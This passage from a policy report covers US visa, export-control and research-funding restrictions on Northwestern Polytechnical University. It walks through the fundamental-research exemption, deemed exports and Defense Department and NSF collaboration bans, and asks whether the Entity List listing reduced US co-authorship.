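The second objection is that the United States loses talent. The National Foundation for American Policy estimated that blocking 1,000 doctoral students in a year costs $210 billion in the expected value of university patents over a decade. That is $210 million per student, which is hard to believe. CSET's figures also suggest that about three-quarters of those affected are master's students. US officials have replied that the policy affects only about 1 percent of the Chinese students in the country, but this understates the effect because it compares one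 year's refusals with all enrolled Chinese students, including undergraduates. The loss is probably modest overall and concentrated in engineering and science departments.

The US government does not publish its list of affected universities, although the American Council on Education, which represents US colleges, has asked for more transparency. The government probably fears that publishing the list would help China evade it, but that reason is not convincing for NPU. Refusal slips have named universities and applicants compare notes, so Beijing can easily work out the main ones. The secrecy does more harm to applicants from less obvious institutions, who may spend months on an application without knowing whether they are eligible for a visa.

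### Changes since 2025

The proclamation lasts until a president ends it. The Biden administration kept enforcing it, and in August 2024 Boston University still described it as in effect. Trump has tightened policy on Chinese students since returning to office and is not known to have withdrawn it, so it is almost certainly still in force in late 2026.

On May 28, 2025, the State Department said it would "aggressively revoke visas for Chinese students" and examine future applications from China and Hong Kong more closely. Consulates were already refusing NPU graduates seeking US doctorates, so the change affected them less than people the proclamation did not cover, including undergraduates and graduates of other Chinese universities. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, estimated that the plan would affect more than 100,000 students if it were read broadly to cover nearly all science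 and engineering fields. It is unclear how many Chinese students have lost their visas as a result.

Two other changes apply to students of every nationality. Since June 2025, applicants for student and exchange visas have had to make their social media profiles public, so even the bachelor's applicant in the example above now faces a closer check. In July 2026 the government issued a rule to replace open-ended stays with fixed ones. CNA's *US limits stays of students, journalists* (2026) reports that it would limit student stays to four years. Since a US doctorate usually takes five or six years, most doctoral students would have to apply for an extension. A federal judge halted the rule on September 14, 2026, according to the University at Buffalo's *Fixed Admission Rule Temporary Pause*, and the old system remains in place until the court decides further.

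## Research collaboration under the controls

Visa refusals keep many NPU researchers out of US laboratories, but Americans can still work with them remotely. The Entity List does not ban joint research, and much of what academics exchange is not subject to the EAR. A US professor can write a paper with an NPU colleague without a license, but could break the law by mailing that colleague a sensor. Funding agencies now impose the stricter limits on joint research.

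### The exemption for fundamental research

BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* excludes from the EAR the technology and software that such research produces, if the researchers intend to publish them. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* define fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish, and for which they have accepted no commercial or national security restrictions. The definition depends on openness rather than subject, so a study of jet engines can qualify.

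Under the exemption, technology and software arising from a collaboration with a university on the Entity List need no license if the work stays within fundamental research, as BIS confirms in its *Entity List FAQs* (2016, updated November 2025). BIS still considers any dealing with a listed organization a red flag, a warning sign that calls for extra checks.

### A joint paper on open data

Suppose a US engineering professor and an NPU colleague write a paper on the airflow over drone wings, using wind-tunnel data that anyone can download. The data are already public, and they intend to publish the results, so neither is subject to the EAR. They can email drafts to each other because, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), a manuscript counts as published once its author sends it to a co-author, foreign or domestic, intending it for publication, even if every journal rejects it.

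The exemption covers what the research produces, but not restricted technology that goes into it, such as unpublished design data from an aircraft company. Since NPU's entry covers everything subject to the EAR, the professor would need a license to share the company's data with NPU even if the data were EAR99. The exemption also does not apply if the company insists on keeping the results or methods secret.

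A separate rule limits the support Americans may give foreign missile programs, regardless of what they send. Writing a paper based on open data is unlikely to break this rule, but privately advising an NPU missile team could.

### A shipped instrument

Suppose the NPU colleague needs a pressure sensor to extend the study, and the professor has a spare one. Sending it requires a license, which BIS would probably refuse. Planning to publish the study does not exempt the sensor, because the exemption covers only information and software. The license requirement applies whether the professor sells, lends or gives the sensor to the colleague, even if the professor carries it to Xi'an in a suitcase.

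The professor can avoid the problem by taking the measurements in the United States and publishing them. The professor can also borrow an instrument from NPU, since BIS has no authority over imports. But the instrument becomes subject to the EAR once it is in the United States, so the professor would need a license to send it back.

Some shipments to NPU would still need a license if it were taken off the Entity List. Under eCFR's *Part 744—Control Policy*, an exporter needs a license for any item that it knows will help to develop or operate a drone or rocket with a range of at least 300 kilometers in certain countries, including China. It also needs a license if it knows that the item is for a drone but cannot find out the range. This rule could matter a good deal to NPU, which designs drones.

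Export Compliance Daily's *Trends in University Disclosures Include Possible Entity List Violations, Biohazards, BIS Says* (2024) describes a settlement between BIS and Indiana University, which had illegally exported genetically modified fruit flies carrying a controlled toxin. The university reported the violation itself, and BIS imposed no fine but required more staff training and other compliance measures.

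### A visiting scholar

An NPU professor's sabbatical in a US laboratory can involve exports even if nothing leaves the country. The EAR treat the release of technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. The export is normally treated as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. A laboratory therefore needs no license to show most Chinese visitors technology that it could send to China without one.

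A visitor from NPU faces a stricter rule because BIS applies a listed university's restrictions to its employees, even those on leave. Its pre-2013 guidance on deemed exports gives the example of an Indian citizen on sabbatical from a listed organization. A US firm could have shared its proprietary technology with other Indians without a license, but it needed one to discuss the technology with this visitor, because the visitor still worked for the listed organization. The 2025 guidance follows the same principle.

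A laboratory that hosts someone from NPU therefore has to establish that person's exact status. The table assumes that the first three people are Chinese citizens without US permanent residence.

| Person in the US laboratory | License needed to share unpublished technology that is subject to the EAR |
|---|---|
| NPU professor on sabbatical | Always, with a presumption of denial |
| NPU student | Only if the technology needs a license for China |
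| Former NPU employee | Only if the technology needs a license for China |
| Former NPU employee who is now a permanent US resident | No |

BIS does not count students as part of their university because students do not owe it the duties an employee does. Enrollment at NPU is still a red flag, and so is past employment there.

A visiting professor on sabbatical can attend seminars, read published work and take part in fundamental research. BIS also allows the laboratory to give the visitor ordinary equipment inside the United States, provided the laboratory does not know that the visitor plans to take it abroad without a license. Sharing unpublished material connected to the research, such as a manufacturer's confidential manual or a company's source code, is more difficult. Export Compliance Daily reports that by 2024 universities had disclosed nine possible violations of the deemed-export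 rules to BIS.

This case has become rare because Proclamation 10043 generally keeps NPU researchers out of the United States. But the same professor can join a video call from Xi'an, and showing unpublished technology on that call is an ordinary export to NPU.

### Defense Department funding

The Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, keeps its own list of foreign institutions under Section 1286 of the 2019 defense act. Its *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* names NPU, with three variant spellings. The department says the list covers 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran whose activities make it more likely that US-funded research will be misappropriated. The University of Southern California's copy, *Department of Defense (DoD) 1286 List*, identifies 27 entries as new on July 23, 2026. NPU is not one of them, so it was already on the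 list.

This list began to matter much more when Congress tied research funding to it. The AAU, an association of leading research universities, traces the funding ban to the defense act for fiscal 2025, which the next year's act extended. The export rules do not restrict fundamental research, but since fiscal 2026 the department may not fund it when a US university does it in collaboration with a listed institution or its employees, or with the institution's equipment.

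The Department of War (2026) explains how its officials should review grant proposals. They must also check several other lists, including the Entity List, so NPU would remain off limits even if the department dropped it from its own list. The consequences for the professor in the airflow example depend on timing:

- If the proposal includes joint work with NPU, the department cannot fund it. An assistant secretary can waive the ban under the 2026 act in the interest of national security.
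- If the professor published a paper with an NPU employee within the past five years, the department requires steps to reduce the risk, which officials choose case by case. They should not reject a proposal for co-authorship alone.
- If the last such paper is more than five years old, the professor needs to do nothing about it.

The department does not count students as affiliated with their university, so a paper written only with an NPU doctoral student does not seem to trigger the five-year rule. Such papers are probably rare, because supervisors are usually authors too.

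In August 2026 the Pentagon told 30 US universities to review their foreign partnerships within two weeks and end the problematic ones, or risk losing funding. *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions* (2026), a republished Associated Press story, quotes an unnamed official as saying that Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Johns Hopkins were among them. Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence.

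By October all 30 audited universities had complied, according to *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026). The Pentagon counted more than 80 "termination-related actions". *Moolenaar* (2026), a statement from the House Select Committee on the CCP, describes these as more than 80 ended collaborations. That may overstate the result, since ending one partnership could take several actions, and some actions were precautionary and concerned institutions not on the list. The total does not show how many actions involved NPU.

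### Other federal funding

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at US universities, plans a similar ban. *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that the NSF used to decide on such collaborations case by case. On July 8, 2026, the agency announced that its money could no longer support work with organizations on 12 US restricted-party lists. According to Ohio State University's summary, the main researchers on an NSF project also could not hold a position at a listed organization or take its research funding during the award.

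The NSF planned to introduce the ban in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, but it is unclear whether the ban is in force. In November the agency dropped, for now, a plan to align its grant rules with a proposal from the White House budget office, according to van Deelen (2026), in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*. The ban on listed organizations follows the Defense Department's approach instead, so it may well survive.

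The budget office's proposal is much broader. China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026) says the proposal is modeled on the Wolf Amendment, which bars scientists from using NASA money for bilateral work with China. Congress has blocked the rule until December 11, 2026. In *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026), the biologists' association AIBS urges its members to seek an extension. For NPU, the rule would mainly close gaps at agencies that have no ban of their own. It would change far more for Chinese universities that are not on any list.

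Congress could also close those gaps by law. The *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, a House bill with a Senate counterpart, would forbid using any federal research award to collaborate with a listed organization or anyone associated with it. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee, calls it common sense not to spend public money on joint work with organizations that threaten national security. Critics reply that the United States has much to learn from Chinese science. Steven Kivelson, a Stanford physicist, told China Daily that Chinese laboratories lead the world in many aspects of making and testing quantum materials. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, warned that less contact would leave Americans knowing less about China's capabilities.

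Those objections are strongest against a ban that covers the whole country. Kivelson's partners were not at restricted institutions. NPU is a harder case for the critics because so much of its research serves the military, and a published method for controlling an underwater vehicle may help a navy as much as an oceanographer. A funding ban can stop the informal part of joint research, such as advice on why an experiment failed, but it does not keep NPU's researchers from reading published results.

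### University policies

Many universities have gone further than the law requires. *General Research Security Requirements*, guidance from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI), names NPU as an example of a restricted university. RPI tells its researchers to assume that the NSF's ban will cover co-authoring a paper from NSF-funded work, although the NSF has not decided whether it will.

The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *DoD, NSF update policies on restricted entities* is stricter than the Defense Department's own ban. It requires researchers who have defense funding, or expect to apply for it, to "immediately identify and cease" collaborations with listed organizations. The Defense Department's ban covers the research described in a proposal, so a separate, unfunded paper with NPU would normally lead only to extra conditions. The University of Illinois urges "extreme caution" even about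 informal collaboration.

Some universities also read the fundamental-research exemption more narrowly than BIS does. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* tells staff that the exemption does not cover collaborations with listed prohibited parties, which is defensible as internal policy but differs from BIS's position on the Entity List.

This caution is understandable because one paper with NPU benefits a university little, while a mistake could put its federal funding at risk. Few professors can keep track of a dozen lists that change frequently, and a blanket rule saves the compliance office from judging every case. But the rule also blocks work that would have been lawful, and the researchers affected may never learn that their university, not the government, ruled it out.

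### Whether the listing reduced collaboration

In an early count published in 2020, the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, found about 250 papers that researchers at more than 100 US institutions had written with colleagues at the Seven Sons between 2013 and early 2019. NPU and Beihang were on the Entity List throughout that period, so their listing did not stop Americans from working with this group of universities.

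Congressional investigators later found much larger numbers when they examined defense-funded collaboration with China as a whole. In 2024 the House committee counted nearly 9,000 papers from roughly a decade with both Pentagon funding and Chinese co-authors. About 2,000 involved institutions linked to Chinese defense research. In a second count, covering June 2023 to June 2025, investigators found about 1,400 papers with Pentagon support and Chinese partners, more than half of them tied to defense institutions. Collaboration therefore continued well after the government tightened its export and visa policies.

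These counts cannot measure the effect of a listing, because they do not show how many papers there would have been without it. NPU's co-authorship with Americans almost certainly grew after 2001, because Chinese universities published little in international journals at the time and joint US-Chinese papers multiplied over the next fifteen years. Even with that growth, NPU might have gained more US partners if it had not been listed.

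Researchers have tried to isolate the effect of listing by comparing listed Chinese universities with unlisted ones, mostly using listings from about 2018 onward. Their results transfer poorly to NPU, which was listed earlier. The later listings came shortly before or during the pandemic, the visa restrictions of Proclamation 10043 and a series of US investigations into scientists with Chinese ties. The pandemic affected all Chinese universities, but the visa restrictions fell hardest on those with military links, which are also the most likely to be listed. A fall in these universities' joint papers could come from the listing or the visa restrictions. The comparison would also exaggerate the loss if Americans moved their projects from listed universities to unlisted ones.

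Comparing NPU with Harbin Institute of Technology, another of the Seven Sons, would better test whether the Entity List itself deters American co-authors. BIS listed NPU years before it listed Harbin in 2020. If the listing deterred co-authors, NPU's share of papers with Americans should have grown more slowly than Harbin's between 2001 and 2018, before most of the other policies began. The two universities differ in size and specialties, so the result would be suggestive at best.

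The listing could be expected to have only a small effect in those years, because it never required a license for a joint paper and until 2016 did not even cover EAR99 goods. It could have deterred co-authors mainly by making them or their universities nervous. Julian Ku, a law professor, predicted this sort of effect in ChinaFile's *The U.S. Recently Erected a New Hurdle to U.S.-China Academic Cooperation* (2019), after the Commerce Department put several Chinese universities on a milder list. He expected no sudden halt to collaboration, but thought US universities might begin to think twice about it.

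Threats to funding appear to work much faster than the Entity List. The 30 universities took their 80 or more actions within about two months of the Defense Department's order. The comparison is imperfect because some of the partnerships may have been with universities such as Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, which the department had added to its own list only that July. Still, the order gave universities a direct financial reason to end lawful research ties, which the export rules had never done.

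### Other countries

Queen Mary University of London opened a joint engineering school with NPU in Xi'an in 2017, sixteen years after the US listing. British law allows the partnership, but the school's British staff would still need a US license to bring in an American instrument for NPU. Canada has moved closer to the US position. Its government included NPU in the list of named research organizations it published in January 2024. Canadian federal agencies refuse grants for work that aims to advance a sensitive technology if any researcher on the project has a post at a listed organization or receives its support. Unlike the Pentagon's ban, the Canadian policy applies only to sensitive technologies, and it does not penalize a researcher for having written a paper with someone at NPU.
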